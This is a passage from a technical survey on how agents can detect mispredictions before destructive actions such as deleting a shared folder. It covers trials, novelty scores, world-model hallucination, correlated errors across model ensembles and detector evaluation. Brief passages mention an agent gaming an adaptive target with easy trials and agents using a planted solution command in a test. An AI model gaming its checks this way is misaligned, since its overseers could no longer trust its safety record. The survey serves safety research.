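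A trial helps only if it would trigger the same error as the full action. Suppose the folder `scratch` contains 1,000 files, one of which is somebody's thesis. Moving ten random files to the trash has a 1% chance of including the thesis, so the trial will almost certainly go well, but this is little evidence that the full action is safe. Renaming the folder tests all 1,000 files, but reveals a problem only if a program or person looks for one of them during the trial. An hour's trial at noon would miss an analysis that runs at midnight, and the owner of the thesis might not open it for a month.

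Errors observed in small physical trials don't always scale to larger movements. If a robot moves 1.5 times as fast as expected on a floor, a planned movement of 10 cm becomes 15 cm, and the agent can scale up the error for longer movements. But a tower of blocks may stand still when a block moves by 1 cm and collapse when it moves by 3 cm.

A trial can be worthwhile even if it misses some mistakes. If an action has a 2% chance of destroying something worth \$1,000, the expected loss is \$20. A trial that reveals 70% of such mistakes reduces the expected loss to \$6, which easily justifies a trial as simple as renaming a folder.

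The agent shouldn't feed trial results into the adaptive update as if trials were ordinary steps. With a 20% target, four successful trials cancel out one miss, so an agent that ran four easy trials before every deletion could be wrong about every deletion and still meet the target. It would be safer to let a failed trial widen the bound or stop the action, but never let a successful trial narrow the bound for the real action.

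## Detecting unfamiliar situations

An agent that relies on trials and adaptive bounds gets a warning only after something unexpected has happened. It could get an earlier warning by measuring how much its situation differs from its world model's training data. A situation unlike that data is *out-of-distribution*, and a number meant to be higher for such situations is a novelty score. With such a score, an agent could stop before using a cleanup tool it has never seen.

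### Four measures of unfamiliarity

1. Distance to the training data. A network turns each input $x$ into a list of features $e(x)$. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far these lie from the mean $\mu_c$ of the nearest class $c$ in the training data, relative to the usual spread $\Sigma$ of the features:
$$d(x)^2 = \min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)$$
Suppose two features vary independently, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other with 0.1. A deviation of 1 adds 0.01 to $d^2$ in the first feature and 100 in the second.
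2. Density. A generative model learns the probability density $p(x)$ of the training data, and the score is $-\log p(x)$.
3. Reconstruction error. An autoencoder compresses the input and then restores it. It learns to do this only for training data, so the score is the damage, $\lVert x - \text{Decode}(\text{Encode}(x))\rVert^2$.
4. Random network distillation, from *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2019). A network $f$ keeps its random starting weights forever. A second network $\hat f$ learns to imitate its output on the training data, and the score is $\lVert \hat f(x) - f(x)\rVert^2$. Since $f$ always gives the same output for the same input, chance in the environment doesn't raise the score.

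Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, built reconstruction error into a planner. Their robot arm pushes grains, pushes a rope or moves a cloth towards a goal shown in an image. The planner adds a penalty for every predicted latent state $\hat z_i$ that the autoencoder restores badly:

$$L = L_{\text{goal}} + w\sum_i \lVert \hat z_i - \text{Decode}(\text{Encode}(\hat z_i))\rVert^2$$

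With the penalty, the final arrangement was 7% closer to the goal for grains, 27% for rope and 42% for cloth. These are the best results among four values of $w$, and each task was tested on only five scenes. With $w = 0.125$, the grains ended up further from the goal than with no penalty. Jing and Boularias didn't measure whether the score was higher for wrong predictions.

### Strange actions with ordinary predictions

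That planner scores only the predicted state, so it can miss an unfamiliar action whose predicted outcome looks familiar. Suppose the agent considers running an obscure tool with an option that appears nowhere in the training data, and the world model predicts that the command will delete only temporary files. The training data is full of such outcomes, so the predicted state gets a low novelty score. The agent has to score the combination of the folder and the command, because that is the unfamiliar part. UNISafe, the robot safety filter based on disagreement, scores transitions for this reason.

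Planning makes the gap worse, because the planner favors any action for which the model wrongly predicts a familiar state close to the goal.

Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, take a middle course and score the predicted state together with the current one, without the action. They train a network $s_\theta$ on real transitions. It receives the current latent state $z_t$ and a next state with noise added, and learns which way to move the noisy state to make it more plausible. In symbols, it estimates the gradient of the log density, and the novelty score is its squared length:

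$$s_\theta(\hat z_{t+1}\mid z_t) \approx \nabla_{\hat z_{t+1}} \log p(\hat z_{t+1}\mid z_t), \qquad D = \lVert s_\theta(\hat z_{t+1}\mid z_t)\rVert^2$$

If a predicted state is far from any state that could follow $z_t$, the network outputs a large correction and $D$ is high. A predicted state in which a car has jumped across the image should therefore get a high score, even if the car's new position looks ordinary.

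Alrasheed and colleagues tested this on two simulated navigation tasks. They labelled a prediction wrong if its error was above the median. $D$ separated wrong from right predictions with an AUROC of 0.80 on one task and 0.69 on the other, while a simple density score scored 0.65 and 0.63. Because the network outputs a correction for each patch of the image, $D$ also indicates which patches are wrong. Applying the correction reduced the error of a single prediction by only 3–6%.

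On the first task, a version of the network that also received the action did no better, again scoring 0.80. A separate network that guessed the action from the two states, and raised an alarm if the guess was wrong, scored 0.49, no better than chance. Alrasheed and colleagues explain that the world model was given the action, so even its wrong predictions tend to match that action. The case for scoring transitions still holds, because checking whether a prediction fits the action is different from checking whether the model has ever seen that action in that situation.

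Checking a prediction against the action matters more on a computer than in a maze. A robot in a maze can reach only a few positions in one step, which means many wrong predictions describe positions it can't reach. A single command can delete almost any set of files. Some command can always produce the outcome "only temporary files are gone", so a score that ignores which command the agent is about to run can't flag that prediction when it is wrong. Alrasheed and colleagues also assume that wrong predictions look different from real states, and they note that this may not hold elsewhere.

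### Three signals from a video world model

The largest study of this kind is *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026). Hansen and Wang call a prediction a hallucination if it looks plausible but doesn't match reality. They assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, including robot arms, walking robots and arcade games, with every action recorded. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and set aside the other ten for later.

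The model works in three stages. An encoder compresses each frame into a latent state, a dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the action, and a decoder turns it back into an image. Hansen and Wang distinguish three kinds of hallucination:

- Perceptual: the encoder and decoder already misrepresent the scene before any prediction. For example, an unfamiliar maze comes out with the walls of a maze from the training data.
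- Action-marginalized: the prediction hardly depends on the action. Hansen and Wang test for this by shuffling the actions and checking whether the model's error grows.
- Scene-diverging: the rollout contains an impossible event, as when the ball in the video game *Pong* jumps back into play after a point.

They then propose three scores that need no labels and no extra training. The *round-trip residual* decodes the predicted latent state into an image and encodes it again:

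$$u_r = \lVert \hat z - \text{Encode}(\text{Decode}(\hat z))\rVert$$

The other two scores depend on how the dynamics model makes a prediction. It starts from random noise and removes it in a few small steps, producing an estimate of the finished state after each one. *Flow instability*, $u_f$, is how much this estimate changes in the second half of the steps. *Inter-seed variance*, $u_s$, is how much the finished states differ when the model starts from different random noise. All three scores rise when a lot is moving in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide each one by the average motion $m$.

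They tested the scores on 9,000 sequences of 24 frames that the model hadn't seen. For each sequence, they measured how much better the rollout matched the real video than repeating the last known frame did. All three scores had a rank correlation of about -0.80 with this improvement, so sequences with higher scores mostly had worse rollouts.

The sequences were new, but they all came from the 200 training tasks. Hansen and Wang report only averages for the ten new tasks. The round-trip residual averaged 1.33 on ten training tasks and 3.86 on the new ones, and the rollouts were far worse there, so the residual rises in unfamiliar environments. We can't tell from the averages whether it distinguishes wrong predictions from right ones within a new task.

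Hansen and Wang report AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94 for detecting divergent scenes on training tasks, but these figures come from comparing whole tasks. As with probes, a score that only separates hard tasks from easy ones can do well in such a comparison.

Motion alone, with no measure of uncertainty, reached 0.93. This may be partly because a scene counts as divergent if the rollout is no better than repeating the last frame, which is hard to beat in a scene that barely moves. Dividing by a small $m$ also makes all three scores large, so some of their agreement with the errors may come from the division.

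The round-trip residual is computed from the predicted state alone, yet it did about as well as the two scores that depend on the action. This is some evidence against the rule that an agent must score transitions. The residual may work because a latent state can keep traces of a strange scene even when the decoded image looks familiar, so encoding that image again gives a different latent state. If the predicted latent state is an ordinary one, the residual will be low no matter how wrong the prediction is.

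### Is a wrong prediction always a gap in the data?

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is "inherently a data coverage issue". Their best evidence is that the system improved when they filled gaps in its training data. They had the agent explore the ten new tasks by choosing actions with a high round-trip residual, and collected 50 runs per task. After training on these runs, the system's average task score rose from 0.28 to 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on runs of random actions instead gave 0.23, and training on runs by experts or human players gave 0.36. Each task had only three test episodes, so the smaller differences could be noise.

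Other results fit the claim less well. The number of training frames hardly predicted which tasks the model would get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.53 for divergent scenes. Counting frames is a crude test, though, because more complicated tasks need more data. The distance to the nearest training examples, the most direct measure of coverage in the comparison, detected divergent scenes with an AUROC of only 0.73. If coverage alone explained the model's errors, one would expect this measure to do better than the indirect ones.

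Changed rules, as in `scratch` or the simulated car's slippery zone, are a harder problem for the claim, because the training data can cover a situation well and still be out of date. The data doesn't cover the new rule, but nobody can detect that gap by comparing the current input with the training data. Adding more records from before the change would only make the input look more familiar. None of Hansen and Wang's experiments changed the rules of a task the model had already learned, so they couldn't have shown this failure.

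### Unfamiliar and wrong are different properties

Suppose an agent predicts the outcomes of 1,000 actions, 900 in familiar situations and 100 in unfamiliar ones. It is wrong 3% of the time in the familiar situations and 40% of the time in the unfamiliar ones.

| | Right prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar situation | 873 (`scratch` holds only temporary files, as usual) | 27 (a colleague now stores results in `scratch`) |
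| Unfamiliar situation | 60 (a new folder, `build_tmp`, also holds only temporary files) | 40 (an obscure tool also deletes linked folders) |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar situations would flag 100 predictions, of which 60 are right. It would catch 40 of the 67 wrong predictions, and its AUROC for wrong predictions would be 0.77. The other 27 wrong predictions occur in familiar situations, so they would all get the lowest possible score. The detector would catch a smaller share of wrong predictions as more situations became familiar to the agent. If only 10 of the 1,000 situations were unfamiliar, it would catch about 4 of 34 wrong predictions.

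Real detectors are also far from perfect at recognizing unfamiliar inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model needed 3.46 bits per pixel value to encode new CIFAR-10 photographs, but only 2.39 bits for photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data. Fewer bits mean a higher density. Each image has 3,072 values, so the model assigned a typical house number a density about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem.

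An input can have high density without being typical. If 3,072 numbers each follow a standard normal distribution, the density is highest where every number is zero. But a random draw almost never lands near that point, because its squared distance from zero is nearly always close to 3,072. A uniform grey image can have high density in the same way. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the variance of the images, since images of house numbers vary less than photographs of animals.

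*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that a better density model wouldn't solve this. Suppose familiar values are normally distributed around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values gives higher novelty scores to values further from 0 in either direction, which separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.86. A score that increases with the value gets 0.92, the best possible, but choosing it requires knowing that unfamiliar values tend to be higher.

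They have similar objections to scores taken from a classifier, a network trained to sort inputs into categories. A classifier learns only the features it uses to separate its own categories. When they trained one to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.54, because training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats. Scores based on the classifier's uncertainty also did badly. Across 14 image models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

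Larger models learn more features, which improves detection, but only slowly as models grow. Choosing the most relevant features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points, but the best features for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image made detection of other kinds worse. This is a problem for an agent, because it doesn't know in advance what kind of unfamiliar situation it will meet.

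Some of these failures would be harmless for an agent. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. More than 95% of the examples from a second collection of such sentence pairs passed as familiar. But the task was the same, so the model may well have judged many of them correctly, and flagging those would only have been a nuisance. Li and colleagues make the related point that in many applications it is better for a model to cope with a mildly different input than to flag it.

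### Language-model agents in new surroundings

Tests of these detectors on language-model agents working with a new website, tool or codebase are hard to find. *AP-OOD* (2026) addresses a related problem: detecting unfamiliar text given to language models that summarize or translate, such as a cooking recipe given to a model trained to summarize news. Unfamiliar situations are harder to detect for agents because a new codebase, for example, consists mostly of text that looks familiar. An agent also usually doesn't have access to its language model's training data, so it can't easily measure how far a new situation is from that data.

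Researchers have instead tested how well agents cope with surprises on their own. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 345 pairs of terminal tasks. Each pair consists of a task that an agent could solve and a version in which the environment was changed to break an assumption the solution depended on, for example by making a folder read-only. The changed task is still solvable and has the same instruction, so it looks familiar even though the rules have changed.

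The average success rate of seven models fell from 84% to 53% on the easiest set of tasks, from 64% to 38% on the second and from 56% to 40% on the third. On the easiest set, GPT-5.5 fell from 97% to 75%. Telling the agents exactly what had changed recovered 72% of the loss on average, so a warning that specific would be valuable. A novelty score would presumably help less, because it is only a number.

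The models usually noticed the change but did not always adapt to it. According to a judge model that read the transcripts, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognized that something was different in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 changed its strategy in 78% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47%. The judge read only runs in changed environments, so there is no corresponding rate of false alarms, in which a model perceives a change that did not happen.

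They also describe agents recognizing a change after running into it. Singh and colleagues kept only changes that made the original solution fail the task's own test. A failed command gives the agent a reason to look again, but if the agent deletes `scratch` after a colleague has stored results there, the command succeeds and frees disk space, so a test like that would pass.

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, 2026) reports that agents often see unexpected information and don't use it. In one test, the documentation stated that a certain command returns the complete solution to the task. Agents saw this in over 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%. Some may have avoided it because it looked like cheating, so the result doesn't prove that they failed to notice it. On a set of terminal tasks, agents found a planted solution in about 80% of runs and used it in 37–50%.

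*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It argues that current language-model agents vary how they sample from a fixed distribution but don't maintain a predictive model of their surroundings that they update as they act. An agent without such a model has no definite prediction to compare an observation with.

A program outside the language model could instead keep a simple record of the agent's past commands. Before each destructive command, it could check whether the agent has used this tool with these options on this folder before, and whether the folder has changed since. This check scores the transition because the record covers both the command and its target. It would flag the obscure cleanup tool the first time the agent tried to use it.

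The record could also reveal the change in `scratch` if it includes the files' owners and the programs that write to them. The folder would then look unfamiliar when a second program starts writing to it, if only one did before. But someone has to choose which details to record before the change happens, because recording everything would make almost every situation look new.

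## When independent estimates share the same error

An agent could use several world models to predict the result of the same action, or combine an ensemble with a probe and a novelty score, and go ahead only if none of them produces a warning. This helps less if the estimates go wrong in the same cases, because their agreement is then weak evidence that the prediction is right.

### The error that disagreement leaves out

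Let $K$ models predict values $f_1,\dots,f_K$ for a quantity whose true value is $y$, and let $\bar f$ be their average. Write each model's error as $f_k - y = (f_k-\bar f) + (\bar f - y)$, square it, and average over the models. The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero. Rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{(\bar f - y)^2}_{\text{squared error of the average}} = \underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k (f_k-y)^2}_{\text{average squared error}} - \underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k (f_k-\bar f)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

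Suppose three models predict that a cleanup will free 9, 10 and 11 GB, but it frees 20 GB. The average squared error is 100.67, the disagreement is 0.67, and the squared error of the average is 100. If the cleanup had freed 10 GB, the disagreement would still be 0.67, but the squared error of the average would be 0.

The left-hand side can't be negative, so the models' average squared error is always at least as large as their disagreement. Strong disagreement therefore proves that some of the models have large errors. But models that share a bias can agree closely and still be wrong, in which case the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty is too low.

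### What five models are worth

Suppose each model's error is the sum of a part that all models share, with variance $\tau^2$, and a part of its own, with variance $\sigma^2$. The correlation between two models' errors is then $\rho = \tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$. Averaging $n$ models reduces only the second part:

$$\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} = (\tau^2+\sigma^2)\,\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}$$

With independent errors, the variance would be $(\tau^2+\sigma^2)/n$. The $n$ models are therefore worth only

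$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Five models with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.5, and even an unlimited number would be worth only $1/0.6 \approx 1.7$.

The agent can't detect a shared error from the predictions alone. Suppose five models each have an error variance of 1, and the correlation between any two models' errors is $\rho = 0.6$. The average of their predictions then has an error variance of $0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68$. The models' disagreement depends only on $\sigma^2 = 0.4$, the variance of the error they don't share, so an agent that assumed independence would estimate the average's error variance at $0.4/5 = 0.08$. Its typical error would be almost three times as large as it expected. To estimate $\rho$, the agent needs past predictions whose true outcomes it knows.

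### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company. One pair, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

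*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But part of such agreement comes from the questions, because raw agreement depends on the number of options and on how tempting the wrong ones are (*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, 2026).

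Several other studies report correlations that can be used directly in the formula. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates, *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested questions about images, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested forecasts. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judgments of which of two responses was better. The last column of the table shows how many independent models would be equivalent to five models with the same correlation.

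| Task | Models | Error correlation | Worth of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical estimates | One model, asked repeatedly | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Numerical estimates | Different small models | 0.59 | 1.5 |
| Questions about images | Same family | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| Questions about images | Different families | 0.53 | 1.6 |
| Forecasts | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Judging responses | Small open models | 0.21 | 2.7 |
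| Judging responses | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.5 |

The first two rows compare repeated sampling with asking different models. Different models are better, but not by much.

The forecasting figure probably exaggerates the problem. When researchers compute error as forecast minus outcome, chance in the outcome counts as shared error. For example, if two forecasters both give every fair coin toss a 50% chance of heads, their errors are perfectly correlated, although neither has made a mistake.

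The last two rows suggest that better models share more of their remaining errors. The three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' test were each right 91–93% of the time, but were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Adjusting for each question's difficulty for the small models hardly changed the correlation among leading models on this dataset. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had already found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

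The pattern has exceptions. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude's and Gemini's deviations across 62 tasks had a correlation of only 0.12, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. But in the forecasting study, Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74. An agent's developer would therefore have to measure the correlation on the kind of predictions the agent makes.

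Even correct pairwise correlations don't determine how often *all* the models are wrong at once. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. There could be four equally likely cases: all three models are wrong, only the first is, only the second is, or only the third is. All three then fail together 25% of the time. But if the four equally likely cases are instead that all three are right, or only the first, second or third is right, then all three never fail together.

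*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that language models all fail together more often than the pairwise correlations between their errors predict. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models tested were wrong on 5.2%, while statistical models fitted to those correlations predicted 2.1–2.3%. The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, and a problem that 67 models all miss may have a faulty answer key. Still, if the result holds for outcome predictions, an agent that trusts unanimous agreement will be wrong more often than the pairwise correlations suggest.

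### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Software engineers had the same hope for independent versions of a program long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, two will almost never be wrong on the same input.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether independently written programs fail independently, using 27 programs by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a "gold" program that had already gone through several million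 test cases.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But on some inputs, eight programs failed together. On such an input, a random choice of three programs would have about a 20% chance of including at least two that failed. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs if their failures had been independent, but in the experiment this happened on 1,255.

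*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five vendors. The agents wrote 23 programs each in Pascal, Python and Rust from the same specification. Shape of Code reports that the programs that passed the acceptance test failed together far more often than expected: 426 times in Pascal (6 expected), 424 in Python (57 expected) and 424 in Rust (6 expected). The nearly identical counts suggest that the agents made much the same mistake in all three languages.

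Using the same specification may have contributed to the shared failures. Some parts of the problem are also harder than others. Knight and Leveson's students worked separately but gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts they had found hardest.

Knight and Leveson describe safety systems that respond when two programs disagree. The Airbus A310 ran two programs for its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs stayed too far apart. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when two programs disagreed. An agent could likewise stop when two world models disagree, without deciding which one is right. But it would get no warning when both models make the same error.

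### Less disagreement in larger models

The disagreement within an ensemble can also shrink as its members get larger. Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained ensembles of ten small networks to recognize handwritten digits, then tested them on pictures of clothing. The mutual information on the clothing averaged 0.228 with the narrowest networks and 0.114 with networks 64 times as wide, although neither had been trained on clothing.

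Kirsch's proposed explanation is that a wide network already averages many different internal predictions, as an ensemble does, so ten wide networks resemble one another more than ten narrow ones do. This is still a hypothesis.

After the collapse, the score still separated clothing from digits, and its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.82 to 0.85, because disagreement about digits fell too. In this test, the collapse therefore affected thresholds more than rankings. If an agent stopped whenever the score exceeded 0.2, replacing its networks with wider ones would remove most of the warnings, even though the new scores would rank the cases slightly better.

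*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures two parts of a language model's avoidable loss in predicting the next token. The visible part is the ensemble's disagreement, and the invisible part is the loss that remains after the ensemble pools its predictions. Both parts shrank as models grew, but the invisible part shrank faster. In the paper's fit for pairs of Qwen models, a tenfold increase in size reduces disagreement by 24% and the invisible part by 47%.

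On this measure, as models get larger, their error shrinks and an ensemble of them reveals a larger share of the error that remains. That share depends on an estimate of how predictable the text is in principle, which nobody knows exactly. It is also an average over ordinary text, so it could grow even if the models kept making the same rare mistakes about destructive commands.

### Where the shared error comes from

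One reason models share errors is that they were trained similarly. Because training an ensemble of large models is expensive, developers often train one model most of the way, then make several copies and finish training each separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate from their fit that models that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the disagreement that fully independent models would have. LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a fixed model, kept only a quarter to a half as much disagreement as full copies that separated at the same late point in training.

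Models with the same architecture can also lose the same information. If a camera-based world model compresses images so heavily that thin cables disappear, every copy will predict that the gripper can move through a cable. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, slightly more than sharing a company did.

Models that have nothing else in common can still make the same error if they all lack the same information. Five models from five companies will all miss the colleague's results in `scratch` if their input doesn't mention those results. In the formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$, this error belongs entirely to $\tau^2$, so adding a sixth model doesn't reduce it.

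Shared errors also affect systems in which one model judges another's prediction. If an agent wrongly predicts that `scratch` contains only temporary files, a judge that makes the same error will approve the prediction. Goel and colleagues tested nine judge models on questions with known answers, without showing the judges the solutions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51%, compared with 41%). Across all nine judges, the scores correlated with the similarity between judge and model (0.84 on average). The correlation was weaker but still present after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

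### Combining methods that read the same features

The same problem arises when an agent combines different methods. Suppose an ensemble predicts a robot's next latent state, and a probe reads the current one to estimate the risk of error. If the image compression has removed the thin cable, both methods receive the same state whether or not the cable is there, so neither can detect it.

Let each detector miss a share $m$ of the wrong predictions, and let $\rho$ now be the correlation between their misses. Both miss the same wrong prediction with probability

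$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

If two detectors each miss 20% of wrong predictions and their misses are independent, both will miss 4% of them. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both will miss 13.6%, so the second detector catches only about a third of what the first one missed. A developer can measure this overlap on predictions known to be wrong, and it is a more useful guide than AUROC for choosing a second detector.

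A probe and an ensemble are most likely to complement each other if they get different inputs or training labels. Labels that record what deletions actually did can give the probe information the ensemble lacks, whereas a semantic entropy probe's labels come only from the model's own samples.

### Asking a different language model

Sampling one model repeatedly can't expose a wrong answer that it always gives. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare its answers with those of other models instead. (An earlier workshop version has the title *Uncovering Confident Failures*.) Let $S_{\text{own}}$ be the average similarity in meaning among the model's own samples, and $S_{\text{cross}}$ the average similarity between its samples and the other models' answers. The scores are

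$$U_{\text{own}} = 1 - S_{\text{own}}, \qquad U_{\text{cross}} = S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{cross}}, \qquad U_{\text{total}} = 1 - S_{\text{cross}}$$

Suppose the agent's model always predicts "only temporary files", so $S_{\text{own}} = 1$ and its own uncertainty is zero. If other models often predict that the user will lose logs as well, and $S_{\text{cross}}$ is 0.6, the total uncertainty is 0.4.

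Hamidieh and colleagues tested this on ten kinds of task, with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They drew two answers from each model, so comparing the models took no more samples than drawing ten answers from one. The total score had a higher average AUROC than the model's own uncertainty on every task they plotted, and the gain was 0.15 on questions that require combining several documents. Among the 5% of answers for which the model's own uncertainty was lowest, wrong answers had clearly higher cross-model disagreement than right ones.

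The results for larger models were mixed. On a set of short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Like other disagreement scores, this one works best when a question has one right answer. Hamidieh and colleagues also warn that the score will be too low if the models were trained on similar data.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a version that needs less computation because the second model doesn't have to write anything. It reads the first model's answer, and the method measures how low a probability it assigns to the answer's words. This also detected wrong answers better than scores from a single model on three standard tests, including school mathematics.

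Comparing two models' answers still misses many errors. Suppose each model is wrong on 20% of questions, and the second is wrong on 60% of the questions the first gets wrong. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time, as in one of Kim and colleagues' datasets. Comparing their answers then catches 64% of the first model's errors. It also raises a false alarm on the 8% of questions that only the second model gets wrong. If they gave the same answer 87% of the time when both were wrong, as in the Colombian law test, the comparison would catch only 48% of the first model's errors.

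Disagreement between models can be a useful warning even when a majority vote doesn't help. On the law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so an agent that acted only when all 15 agreed would have been wrong on at most 1.6% of them. It would also have stopped very often, which may be acceptable before a deletion but not before every command.

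### Models that differ on purpose

If separately trained models turn out too similar, a developer can try to make them differ. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues penalized agreement between models during training. This increased disagreement, but mostly by making the individual models worse, so the pooled predictions hardly improved. Changing the order of the training data along with the random starting weights increased disagreement by only about 4%.

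Mixing strong and weak models is more promising, but a larger effective size does not guarantee better decisions. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the errors of leading models and small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 and majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three best models alone reached 93.3%. Weak models make many mistakes that strong models don't, which lowers the correlation without revealing the strong models' errors.

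Training the models on different data would help more directly if some of the data contained the missing fact. Suppose one of five machines runs a service that repeats deletions on a shared drive, and a developer trains a separate world model on each machine's records. Four models will predict only a local deletion, and the fifth will predict that the shared copy disappears too. If all five models were trained on all the records, they might all learn the more common outcome. But each specialized model has less data, so it will probably raise more false alarms. No published experiment seems to have tested whether world models trained on deliberately different records catch more harmful mispredictions.

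### Checks with another source of information

A simulator or a fixed rule can catch an error that all the models share if it uses information they don't have. For `scratch`, a short program could list the files' owners and block the deletion if any file belongs to someone else. This rule would protect the colleague's results however confident the models were. It wouldn't detect that another program needs the folder at midnight, because file ownership doesn't show that.

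There is little evidence on how much such checks help agents. The closest result is from Zhong and colleagues' file system, whose list of actual changes usually led agents to reverse the damage. But that check comes after the command and works only if the command can be undone. Knight and Leveson could count shared failures only because they had the gold program to compare the others with. If they had accepted the majority's output as correct, they would have missed any mistake that most of the programs made.

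A simulator trained on the same logs as the world model will probably omit the same background services. A rule written by a coding agent isn't necessarily independent, since agents from five vendors made overlapping mistakes when they worked from one specification. A disposable copy of the real system avoids these shared errors for the services it includes, but it too will omit the shared drive unless someone connects one.

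## Measuring whether uncertainty signals catch harmful mispredictions

Average accuracy is the wrong target for a detector when harmful mispredictions are rare, because it mostly reflects how the detector handles actions that need no alarm. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, and 50 of them follow from harmful mispredictions. A detector that never raises an alarm classifies 99.5% of the actions correctly but prevents no harm. A detector that catches 80% of the harmful mispredictions and raises false alarms on 10% of the other actions classifies only about 90% correctly, yet it could prevent most of the damage.

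The detector that does raise alarms finds 40 harmful mispredictions, misses 10 and raises 995 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of its alarms are real. In general, if a share $\pi$ of actions follow from harmful mispredictions, and a detector catches a share $r$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

With $\pi = 0.5\%$ and $r = 80\%$, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.4% before half of the alarms were real.

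### The price of an alarm

False alarms matter less if checking is cheap. *Harm-weighted loss* takes this into account by adding up the damage the detector misses and the cost of the checks it causes:

$$L = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{missed}} \ell_i + c\,N$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the damage from missed misprediction $i$, $c$ is the cost of a check and $N$ is the number of alarms. Say that each of the 50 harmful mispredictions would cost $1,000, and that a check always prevents the damage:

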